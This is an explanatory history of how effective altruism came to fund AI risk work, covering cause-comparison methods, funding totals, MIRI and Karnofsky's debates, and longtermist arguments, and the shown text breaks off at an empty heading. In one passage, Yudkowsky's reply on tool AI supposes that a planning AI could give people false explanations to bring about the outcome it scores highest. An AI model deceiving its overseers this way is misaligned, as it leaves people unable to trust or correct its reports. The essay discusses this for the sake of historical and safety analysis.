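# How effective altruism took up AI risk, and who has paid for the work

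## What effective altruism is and how philanthropy pays for research

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. It began around 2007 by comparing charities, mostly those that fight disease and poverty in the poorest countries. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, is putting $1 billion in 2026 towards reducing catastrophic risks, including those from advanced artificial intelligence, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and most of the history of its funding took place under that name.

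### The first organisations and the name

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell to investigate charities with the kind of analysis they had learned at a hedge fund. Two years later the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, with the trainee physician Bernadette Young, launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. It began with 23 members. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd extended this approach beyond donations to careers by founding 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and is named for the number of hours in a working life.

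The two Oxford groups wanted to hire staff, and needed a parent legal entity to do so. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (MacAskill, 2019) recounts that 17 people connected with the groups voted in December 2011 to call this entity the Centre for Effective Altruism. They expected it to have no public presence. In March 2012, Kaufman was still considering "Smart Giving" and "Optimal Philanthropy" as alternatives to the new term in *A Name for a Movement?* (2012), but by February 2013 he noted that the community had settled on "effective altruism". It is therefore convenient but slightly anachronistic to speak of effective altruists in 2007.

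MacAskill divides effective altruism into an intellectual project, working out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and a practical one, acting on the answer. His definition doesn't specify a cause or require any particular sacrifice, and its working assumption is that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. He says effective altruists don't rely only on randomised trials, although many people believe they do. He includes estimating the probability of human extinction over the next two centuries in the project, for example, even though no trial can measure it. The movement probably could not have taken up AI risk if it had required evidence from trials.

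### How effective altruists compare causes

A cause, or cause area, is a problem such as malaria or AI risk that a donor treats as a unit when deciding where to give. Open Philanthropy described it as a field in which a funder must build up expertise and contacts to give well, and considered choosing a field the most important decision a philanthropist makes. It compared fields by importance (how many individuals a problem affects and how badly), neglectedness (how little attention and money the problem gets from others), and tractability (how much progress extra money could bring).

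Funders have reason to consider how neglected a problem is as well as how important it is. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but attracts roughly 100 times as much research funding, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. So a researcher with a good idea about tuberculosis is more likely to be short of money than one with a good idea about cancer.

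*A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the careers group 80,000 Hours, turns the tests into quantities. Importance is the good that would come from solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that doubling the resources would solve, and neglectedness depends on how much people already spend. Multiplying the three gives the good that an extra dollar does. The figures below are invented and assume that a small rise in spending achieves a proportional part of what a doubling would.

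| Invented figures | Cause A | Cause B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years of life gained if the whole problem were solved | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Present yearly spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Share of the problem that doubled spending would solve | 10% | 2% |
| Rise in spending from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of the problem that the extra $1 million would solve | 0.01% | 0.2% |
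| Healthy years gained from the extra $1 million | 100 | 400 |

Cause B is a fifth the size of Cause A and a fifth as tractable, but an extra million dollars does four times as much good there because so few others fund it. If spending on Cause B rose to $100 million and nothing else changed, the next million would gain only 40 healthy years, and Cause A would be the better choice.

The method has weak points that matter for AI. 80,000 Hours concedes that tractability is usually the hardest of the three to score, because it requires a forecast. Narrow causes also tend to rank above broad ones, so an advocate can raise a problem's rank by defining it more narrowly. The largest difficulty is comparing unlike goods. On the scale that 80,000 Hours uses, a 0.1% cut in the risk of human extinction is worth as much as saving 100 million years of healthy life every year, about the value of curing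 cancer. That comparison reflects longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time, and 80,000 Hours calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain. Someone who gives future people less weight can apply the same three tests and rank AI well below malaria.

Coefficient Giving now gives the importance test much more weight than it did a decade ago, and the tractability test somewhat less, because it has found that apparently hopeless problems can become tractable within a few years. The change favours causes like AI risk, where the stakes may be enormous and nobody can say with confidence what a grant will achieve.

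### AI risk, and why few people took it seriously

AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes a catastrophe. Someone might use an AI system to develop a biological weapon, or a system might fail where lives depend on it. People might also lose control of AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which defines loss of control in nearly the same words, pointed to early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were "an imminent concern". AI safety is the research and policy work meant to reduce these dangers.

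No such systems existed in the 2000s, so the case for worry rested on argument. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) pressed that case hardest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and, by MIRI's own account, aimed to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that such AI might not share human values, and the institute turned to that problem. It took its present name in January 2013 (MIRI, 2013).

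The argument started from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 idea that a machine clever enough to improve its own design would then find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that the institute's purpose is to reduce the risk of such an explosion ending in catastrophe.

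Computer scientists had heard bold forecasts before. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half, a prediction that Open Philanthropy later collected with others from the period. Half a century later, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported that researchers openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman chaired the panel of leading researchers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. Its members doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control would happen, and suggested that scientists reassure the public. They also wanted more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems. The interim report gives little of the reasoning behind the panel's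 doubts, so it is better evidence of what leading researchers believed than of whether they were right.

Who gave the warnings also mattered. In a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and had seemed alarmist. He said the mood changed about five years after the panel, mainly because machines were beginning to see and hear.

Karnofsky came across the same arguments in 2007, the year he started GiveWell. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he recalled finding them fascinating, while many people he spoke to thought them "wacky" and "silly". He felt unqualified to judge, so he took the lack of expert endorsement as a sign that good counterarguments existed. That is a sensible rule for a donor without technical training, as long as the experts have looked into the question.

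### The forms that money takes

Funders can pay for research through general support, which an organisation spends as it sees fit, or through project grants, which pay for a particular piece of work. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, receives both from Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $2.74 million in March 2026 for a public tracker of data centres and $22.7 million in general support that October. General support lets a director hire people for the long term and drop a line of research that fails. A project grant gives the funder more say, and the funding ends when the project does.

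In regranting, a funder gives other people budgets to make grants on its behalf. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, runs a regranting program for quick decisions. According to Manifund, about 40 people each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. The funder gains speed and a wider circle of contacts but gives up some control over which grants are made.

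A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. In the United States, a donor can pay into one, claim the tax deduction for that year and recommend grants from it later. The charity legally controls the money in the meantime. Years may pass after the gift before any of the money reaches a researcher.

An equity investment buys part of a company, and the investor may get the money back with a profit or lose it, whereas a grant is not repaid. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving has begun to invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in companies its AI policy grants might affect. The same money could therefore be counted twice, as funding for an AI company and as a donation to fight malaria.

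Any of these sums may be a pledge to give in future, a decision or a payment. In his 2019 chapter, MacAskill reports that more than 3,500 people had pledged over $1.5 billion to effective charities across their lifetimes, and that Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was distributing over $200 million a year. The pledged total is about seven times Good Ventures' yearly giving, but it depended on decades of income that the donors had yet to earn. Some pledges also carry conditions. Tallinn offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme for dividing donors' money, provided that other funders put in the same amount.

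A commitment is firmer, because the funder has approved a grant or set money aside, but the amount can still change, and a laboratory can't use the money to meet its payroll until it is paid. Coefficient Giving committed $175 million in 2026 to opportunities that GiveWell recommends, and in July raised the figure to $1 billion. One response on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, was titled *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion*, although the money was an allocation for the year to charities that GiveWell picks. SFF cut the recommended total for its main 2026 round by about $1.4 million within two weeks of publishing it, and withdrew one recommendation.

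### Why the totals do not add up

Suppose a donor puts $1 million into a donor-advised fund in 2024. The fund sends the money to a regranting programme in 2025, and the programme pays it to a laboratory in 2026. The donor, fund and programme can each truthfully report a gift of $1 million, and an adviser who suggested the route can report having "directed" the same amount. The reports add up to $4 million, although the laboratory received only $1 million. Coefficient Giving (2025) used "directed" in this broad sense when it announced that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014, a total that includes other donors' money as well as that of Good Ventures.

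Manifund's table of 13 funders totals about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the first counts money that funders had given and the second mostly what they expected to give. The largest entry for 2026, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, is an allocation to catastrophic risks in general. Some of the other entries are rough. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, the notes to an earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated a full-year figure by doubling half a year's growth. Money can also appear in two rows, for example when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. Manifund thinks such overlaps are too small to alter the broad picture. That is probably right for this table, where mixing plans with grants distorts the comparison far more.

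Totals for AI safety funding depend on who counted the money, at what stage, and which work they included, even for a single funder in a single year. Coefficient Giving's public database lists $324.3 million of grants from its main AI fund in 2025. Manifund's table has $409 million because it adds a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving reported commitments of $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building (the training, institutions and careers that a lasting research field needs).

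### Dates, 2000 to 2026

| Year | Events |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute, later MIRI |
| 2005 | The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford |
| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld found GiveWell |
| 2009 | Giving What We Can starts; the panel of AI researchers reports its doubts about loss of control |
| 2011 | 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism start; GiveWell and Good Ventures begin the partnership that becomes Open Philanthropy |
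| 2012 | Karnofsky publishes his objections to the Singularity Institute |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI; Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others found the Future of Life Institute |
| 2015 | The Future of Life Institute holds a conference on AI and runs a grant competition with money from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | Karnofsky argues publicly that AI risk is an outstanding cause for philanthropy |
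| 2017 | Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell |
| 2019 | SFF starts; Georgetown University opens the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies AI policy |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI employees found the AI company Anthropic |
| 2022 | The FTX Future Fund opens in February; FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, goes bankrupt in November |
| 2023 | Hundreds of AI professors and the heads of leading AI companies sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI |
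| 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute closes |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | Moskovitz joins Tallinn as a funder of SFF's main round; the Long-Term Future Fund, a small EA fund that had supported AI safety, announces that it will close |

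## How rationalists and effective altruists converged on AI risk, 2007 to 2016

In 2007 Karnofsky and Hassenfeld were looking for charities that could prove their results, while the Singularity Institute was raising money to prepare for advanced AI, which nobody yet knew how to build. By 2016 the two groups' supporters overlapped, and Karnofsky, who had publicly advised against giving to the institute, was urging philanthropists to take up AI risk. His change of mind is well documented because he explained his reasoning both before and after it.

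### Where the two groups met

The institute drew much of its support from the rationalist community, the people who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and, later, LessWrong to study how to reason better. Yudkowsky wrote many of the essays they read. In 2007 Karnofsky met several rationalists, including Michael Vassar, who was the institute's president by 2010, and Carl Shulman, who was on its staff by 2011. They told him that the best way to do good was to reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. They said AI was an especially important source of that risk.

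In a 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky recalled liking the way these people argued. They spelled out why they believed things, and cared more about intense debate than about politeness. But the arguments for their conclusions seemed to him short and abstract, and when he shared them with friends, the general response was that they "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly".

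He remembered charity as a rare subject on LessWrong until a member posted a case for generous and effective giving in mid-2010. Later that year the site held a contest, *$100 for the best article on efficient charty*, for an essay that would introduce the idea to a bright newcomer without jargon. Two entrants won jointly. Meanwhile, GiveWell was attracting donors who would later matter to AI. In *Guest post from Jason Fehr*, on GiveWell's blog, one donor thanked another, Dario Amodei, for an earlier post about choosing charities. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic.

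GiveWell's readers were also asking about the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky answered in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), named after the institute's conference, which he planned to attend that year. He thought AI carried enormous risks and possible benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think the institute was a good place to donate.

In the comments, he debated this with the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who later became his colleague and housemate. Karnofsky suspected the institute's supporters of falling for Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle Yudkowsky had named. In one version, a stranger promises you an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives more than the wallet is worth. Anyone who trusts the multiplication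 will therefore hand over the wallet.

Beckstead compared giving to voting. In some swing states, one vote has about a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding a US presidential election, yet people don't dismiss voting as a Pascal's mugging. An effort with the same chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save seven lives in expectation, since a one-point cut would save an expected 70 million of the seven billion people alive. It would lower the risk by one in a billion in expectation, and Beckstead found it plausible that a lifetime of well-chosen donations could do that much.

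Karnofsky accepted this kind of arithmetic. He said he would pay to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number. But he had no such number for the institute, and couldn't place its chance of success above any threshold. Beckstead answered that people can often be sure a probability is at least one in a thousand, or one in a million, without knowing what it is. Karnofsky granted that someone confident that the institute's chance exceeded 0.01% should reach a different conclusion. So their disagreement was about whether there was evidence for any such minimum.

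The institute's staff rejected the mugging argument too. When Karnofsky interviewed several of them in 2011, they said that others might use it on their behalf but they did not. The institute was then spending about $500,000 a year. It gave visiting fellows room and board for a few months, and in some cases $1,500 a month as well, partly to bring interesting people into the group. Karnofsky asked for achievements that an outsider could recognise, such as a patent or a successful speech-recognition program. The staff replied that publishing techniques useful for building advanced AI might bring forward the danger they wanted to prevent. That may have been prudent, but it left outsiders with little evidence of the staff's ability.

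### Karnofsky's case against the institute in 2012

He published his full objections in 2012 as *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted only on LessWrong because he expected everyone interested to see it there. It began with the institute's case as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, somebody might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. The AGI would probably act to maximize a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, and humans would be unable to stop it. The institute therefore wanted a theory of how to make the utility function "Friendly", or reasonably in line with what people want, before anyone built such a machine.

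Karnofsky thought that an AGI built to this plan would be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if its makers had a formal argument that it was Friendly, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it, he put the chance of disaster above 90%. The programmers might have written their values down wrongly, or chosen values with consequences they hadn't foreseen. The machine might also pursue good values with a mistaken picture of the world. The institute itself argued that a small error in any of these could be catastrophic, and nobody could test the theory by experiment first. Karnofsky quoted a LessWrong comment about cryptography, where researchers still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice.

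He preferred building tools to building agents, and gave Google Maps as an example. It scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. The driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. Google Maps isn't trying to maximise anything in the world, so it has no reason to trick the driver.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as two sets of instructions with the same beginning. Both use the available data to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then explains the calculation to a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. He believed that programmers could keep calculation and action separate in nearly all existing software, and saw no reason why AGI should be different. He thought people could experiment safely with an AGI in tool form and even use it to work on Friendliness. He argued that the institute was encouraging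 the more dangerous approach by assuming that AGI had to be an agent.

Some supporters had told him that people would build agents anyway, in a race for power. He replied that anyone reckless enough to do so was unlikely to slow down and apply a theory of Friendliness, and that stopping such people would take security measures.

Karnofsky also found the institute's scenario too specific. It seemed to depend on a sudden jump to AGI, whereas specialised programs were already overtaking people in one field after another and might change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant. He admitted having no tight argument for his other 90% figure, the chance of disaster, and both figures are best read as strong hunches.

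The rest of the critique concerned the organisation. Its supporters often implied that they were unusually rational, but Karnofsky saw few achievements to support this. Staff seemed to spend most of their time on work other than research, such as blog posts and rationality training. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's $541,080 budget. He concluded that withholding money would probably help its mission more than giving would. He still considered the wider cause fairly promising, and suggested that committed donors put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for better organisations.

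### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or mistaken but never clearly answered in writing. The institute reported that it had won judgments against two former employees for the stolen money and had tightened its financial controls. It agreed that Friendly AI might be too hard for anyone, but argued that not trying would be worse.

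Yudkowsky answered the tool proposal in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, with contributions from Muehlhauser and Shulman. He argued that a tool able to plan better than humans would raise many of the same problems as an agent. Such a program can't examine every possible action, so it must search selectively, and its answer depends on how it searches. His example was Rubik's Cube, where it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves and another 15 to find a program that could solve every position in 20. A machine that could beat human planners at such problems would have to do original research and write its own programs, which Google Maps does not do.

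Having the machine explain its plans would help less than Karnofsky supposed. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people might not be able to check that the protein would fold as the machine predicted. If the machine chose its explanations by their results, it might also give a false one, because people acting on it would produce the outcome the machine scored highest.

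Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally takes the form of a tool. A computer reallocates its memory without human approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. In many cases, consulting a human is not worth the trouble.

Yudkowsky was closer to right on this point. Karnofsky had expected tools to be the default, but the Singapore Consensus raised concerns in 2026 about highly autonomous, goal-directed systems, which act for themselves. However, Yudkowsky replied only to the argument about tools, and Karnofsky's objection to relying on an untested theory of Friendliness doesn't depend on tools being the default.

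### San Francisco, 2013 and 2014

GiveWell moved from New York to San Francisco in 2013. The institute, now called MIRI, was already in the Bay Area. Karnofsky began to meet more people who worked in AI and to see more of the effective altruists who worried about it. By 2016 he was sharing a house with Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and then joined Open Philanthropy.

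Agreement came slowly. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Karnofsky was still asking MIRI's leaders who was doing what. He met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser again in January 2014 to find out where they differed. The transcript, *01-16-2014 conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky*, opens with Yudkowsky saying that he knew Karnofsky's opinions on existential risk mainly from the Effective Altruism Summit, one of the events where the two groups now mixed.

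By then Karnofsky was taking global catastrophes seriously, and they accounted for about half of GiveWell's brief investigations into new causes. He saw little point in singling out the ones that might kill everyone. On a whiteboard he drew a curve of living standards and human control over nature, flat for most of history and then rising steeply. Nobody fully understood why it had risen, he said, so any unprecedented disaster might end the rise for good. Yudkowsky objected that a disaster with a 90% chance of ending humanity's prospects is 90 times worse than one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky agreed with the arithmetic, but thought their guesses far too rough to support such fine distinctions.

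Yudkowsky then suggested that, at a deeper level, Karnofsky expected the future to grow out of present trends, while people like Yudkowsky expected something new, such as a self-improving AI, to determine how things turned out. Karnofsky had agreed, for the sake of argument, that the far future was enormously valuable, but the two still disagreed about which risks to study. So at this stage, their forecasts of AI divided them at least as much as their values did.

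### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky and his colleagues began a short investigation of AI risk that same month. He had been doubtful mainly because of the lack of expert endorsement. Friends in the field now gave him the impression that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject, or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and had no particular rebuttal. By June 2014 his best guess was that work on AI risk had a reasonable chance of being useful, and that the shortage of such work was not due to well-founded confidence that it could wait.

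How much the experts' silence should count against AI risk depends on why they are silent. Suppose, using invented figures, that a donor starts by thinking it 50% likely that AI risk is real, and assumes that experts would stay silent 20% of the time if it were real and 80% if it were not. Their silence then lowers the probability to 20%. But if experts haven't examined the question, they are equally likely to be silent in both cases, and the probability returns to 50%. The donor has lost a reason for doubt but gained no new reason to believe that AI is dangerous, so someone who found MIRI's argument weak to begin with should still find it weak.

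The experts hadn't been completely silent, either, since the 2009 panel had put its doubts on record.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, gave the field a much stronger reason to respond. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) expressed some surprise that such a dense book had become a best-seller. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead it won a good deal of praise, including from public figures. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving an AI system objectives that match human values. Friends told Karnofsky that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. He didn't find the published criticisms compelling, and none of those he saw from researchers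 used his distinction between tools and agents.

Praise from public figures is strong evidence of the book's reach but very weak evidence about AI. Russell's agreement is better evidence because he knew the technology, though he was one researcher among thousands. The weakness of the criticism is probably the best evidence. Anyone with a decisive objection now had a large audience for it, so the absence of one meant more than it had in 2012. Even so, Karnofsky was judging technical criticism as an outsider who had earlier felt unqualified to assess MIRI's arguments at all.

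The Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015. In *The AI Wars*, the institute's own review of the year, Conn (2015) wrote that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of the year and that this soon changed. The institute had organised the conference, so it had an interest in saying so. The conference convinced Karnofsky, who relied partly on reports from it, that there were no hidden counterarguments to concern about AI risk. He now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the problem than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

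Researchers who accept an invitation to an AI safety conference are unlikely to be typical of their field, so the meeting was a poor guide to what most researchers thought. It was a better test of whether a strong rebuttal existed, since someone there might well have known of one. Karnofsky considered the open letter that followed too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

Developments in AI gave Karnofsky a different kind of reason. Researchers were excited about deep learning, which trains large networks of simple computing units on data, and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning made it look easier to build an agent than a tool. Both methods also produced systems that were very hard to inspect, and his 2012 proposal had depended on people being able to read the machine's calculations before acting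 on them. These developments were direct evidence that the safer design might not be available, though they couldn't show that the agents people built would have harmful goals.

Karnofsky's standards for philanthropy were also changing. He had criticised the institute for lacking feedback loops, in which people try something, see how it goes and adjust. After studying 100 claimed successes of philanthropy and reading about the history of science, he decided that people had sometimes achieved a great deal mainly by thinking ahead. He cited Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who argued from simple principles for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women. Thinkers who turned out to be right tend to be the ones remembered, so Karnofsky tried to correct for this by looking for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own subjects. He found fewer than he expected.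 At most, these findings make speculative projects more attractive, whether or not they concern AI.

By early 2015 Karnofsky accepted that the risk was real. He then wondered whether the new attention and a large gift from Elon Musk meant that AI risk was no longer neglected. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, after further study.

### How much did his friends matter?

Karnofsky came to think more highly of effective altruists as he took AI risk more seriously, and he said that each change had helped cause the other. As he came to respect the community's thinking, he gave its arguments about AI more weight, and a main reason he respected it was that it had noticed AI risk early. This reasoning is somewhat circular, so a donor who treated the danger of AI and the good judgement of the people warning about it as independent findings would be counting some of the evidence twice.

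Karnofsky had other grounds for trusting them. Shulman impressed him as widely read and critical of his sources. Key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute turned out not to rely on tiny probabilities, and generally expected to be able to argue that the scenarios they cared about were at least 1% or 10% likely. MIRI had become better organised. Open Philanthropy had applied its tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability to farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, two other causes popular with effective altruists, and rated both outstanding. This showed that his judgement agreed with theirs, but there were no results yet to show whether either was right.

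Karnofsky himself raised the question of his social circle and called it a factor, "though a relatively minor one". Living with Beckstead had exposed him to more of the community's views. His other housemates sympathised with effective altruism but were not closely involved, and he saw few of its members socially outside work.

The estimate may be honest and still too low, since people are poor judges of what has influenced them. Friends also gave him much of his information. He learned largely through them what AI researchers thought of MIRI's concerns, the point on which he changed his mind most. But his earlier scepticism had drawn on friends too. In 2011 he was talking to people in technical jobs outside the community, who often found the idea of tool AI intuitive. His move to San Francisco changed whom he could ask, and so probably what he heard, even if nobody pressed him to agree.

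### The arguments around EA Global in 2015

Others close to the movement were alarmed by the same shift. The Effective Altruism Global conference took place at Google's campus in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Dylan Matthews, a journalist at Vox, knew effective altruists mostly as people who gave to health charities and campaigned for farm animals. He recalled in *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026) that AI risk dominated the event. Bostrom, Russell and Musk discussed it on the main panel with Nate Soares of MIRI, and most of the attendees Matthews met wanted to talk about it.

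Matthews's report for Vox, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), described a movement that was largely white, male and employed in technology. Computer science majors, he wrote, had convinced each other that the best way to save the world was computer science research. Several attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison. When he raised doubts, they usually answered that even a tiny reduction in AI risk outweighed any work on poverty, because 10<sup>52</sup> people might live in the future. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (Ball, 2021) reproduced that passage and Matthews's objection that such logic could defend almost anything.

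In *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, Ryan Carey pointed out that MIRI had disowned this argument years earlier. He said MIRI didn't need tiny probabilities, because the median AI researcher gave even odds of human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050. He also rejected the charge of self-interest, since Yudkowsky had set out to build AI and had to change course, while Russell was already an established professor when he became concerned. Carey added that if the people warning about AI had not been computer scientists, critics would have dismissed them as uninformed.

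Carey argued less convincingly that people unsure about Matthews's doubts should move their estimates towards 50%. Not knowing whether a research programme will work is no reason to give it even odds. One commenter answered that a donation could have almost any small chance of success, and that the case for giving depended on a minimum chance that nobody had established. Beckstead and Karnofsky had argued over much the same point in 2010. The commenter, who had been at the conference, also confirmed that people there used the tiny-probability argument, whatever MIRI's position was.

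Another reader asked for evidence that anyone could improve the outcome, which Carey called the harder question. He listed the popular book, the millions of dollars in donations, the dozens of supportive experts and the meetings with governments, and admitted that none of these yet showed how to make AI friendly. He still thought a young and growing field had a reasonable chance of finding out. Matthews had also warned that safety work might speed up AI itself. Carey replied that safety work included political and strategic work as well as technical research, and that not all of it was likely to backfire.

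Several effective altruists wrote in *Effective altruism is a big tent* that the article was well worth reading and that they needed to take its criticisms seriously. Jeff Kaufman addressed the movement's doubters in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), imagining someone who believed that money for AI risk might as well be burnt and who therefore tried to keep people away from effective altruism altogether. In a talk to effective altruists, *Why Global Poverty?*, he defended global poverty, the movement's original cause, against the main rivals he heard about, including existential risk and animal suffering.

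In April 2026 Matthews wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong about AI. Like Karnofsky, he had assumed that mainstream institutions would have reacted if the danger were serious, and he now thinks they are much worse at prediction than he had believed. Chris Olah, whom he met in 2015, went on to help found the study of what happens inside AI systems and co-found Anthropic. Amanda Askell, whom he also met that year, went on to shape the personality of Anthropic's model Claude.

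Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, which has a stake in the question. But AI's progress since 2015 supports his main concession, that the technology would advance quickly and matter enormously. That doesn't settle whether the early donations made AI any safer. Matthews also doesn't say he should have adopted the views of the people he met at the conference, who disagreed about how dangerous AI was and still do.

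## The case for the far future and how many effective altruists accepted it

The people who told Matthews in 2015 that global poverty was a "rounding error" were repeating a rough version of an argument Bostrom published in 2003. Philosophers in and around effective altruism later spelled out its premises, answered objections and named the resulting view longtermism. Longtermism became the movement's best-known reason for ranking AI above malaria, but fewer than half of the respondents to a 2022 survey agreed with its strong form.

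### The argument, from Bostrom to Beckstead

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying the settlement of space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Despite these losses, Bostrom concluded that developing technology safely matters far more than developing it quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

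Bostrom addressed mainly utilitarians, who want to maximise total wellbeing. Beckstead, who had debated Karnofsky in 2010, tried to reach a similar conclusion from broader assumptions in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013). He had four premises:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future (its possible values, weighted by their probabilities) is astronomically great.
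3. Some things people could do now would change the course of that future by more than a ridiculously small amount. An improvement of one part in a million would be enough.
4. If the future is that valuable and people can change it that much, then what matters most for the world as a whole is doing what is best for its long-run course.

For the first premise, he gave our descendants at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if they did, at least a 1% chance of settling other stars and lasting 100 trillion years. Together these imply at least a 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting 100 trillion years, or an expected future of at least 10 billion years. Nearly all of that expected future comes from an outcome he was willing to treat as very unlikely.

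The second premise needs moral assumptions as well. One is that the value of a period of history doesn't depend on what happened in other periods. Suppose world leaders are about to pay for a defence against asteroids when scientists discover that a vast, happy civilisation existed elsewhere long ago. Beckstead thought it would be absurd to cancel the project on the grounds that the universe had already contained plenty of good lives. He also assumed that extra periods of good lives make history better, that a gamble is worth its expected value, and that it makes no moral difference when something happens. He illustrated the last assumption with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. If you leave broken glass in a wood, a child might cut herself on it in 10 years or in 110. An economist who discounts the future by 5% a year must count the earlier injury as more than 100 times worse.

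None of this is specific to AI. Beckstead took no position on whether donors should target particular dangers or something as broad as better education, and he said he didn't have great confidence in his thesis. But he was well placed to spread it. He had been research director of Giving What We Can, had worked at GiveWell and sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism, according to *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser 2013).

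### The word and the books

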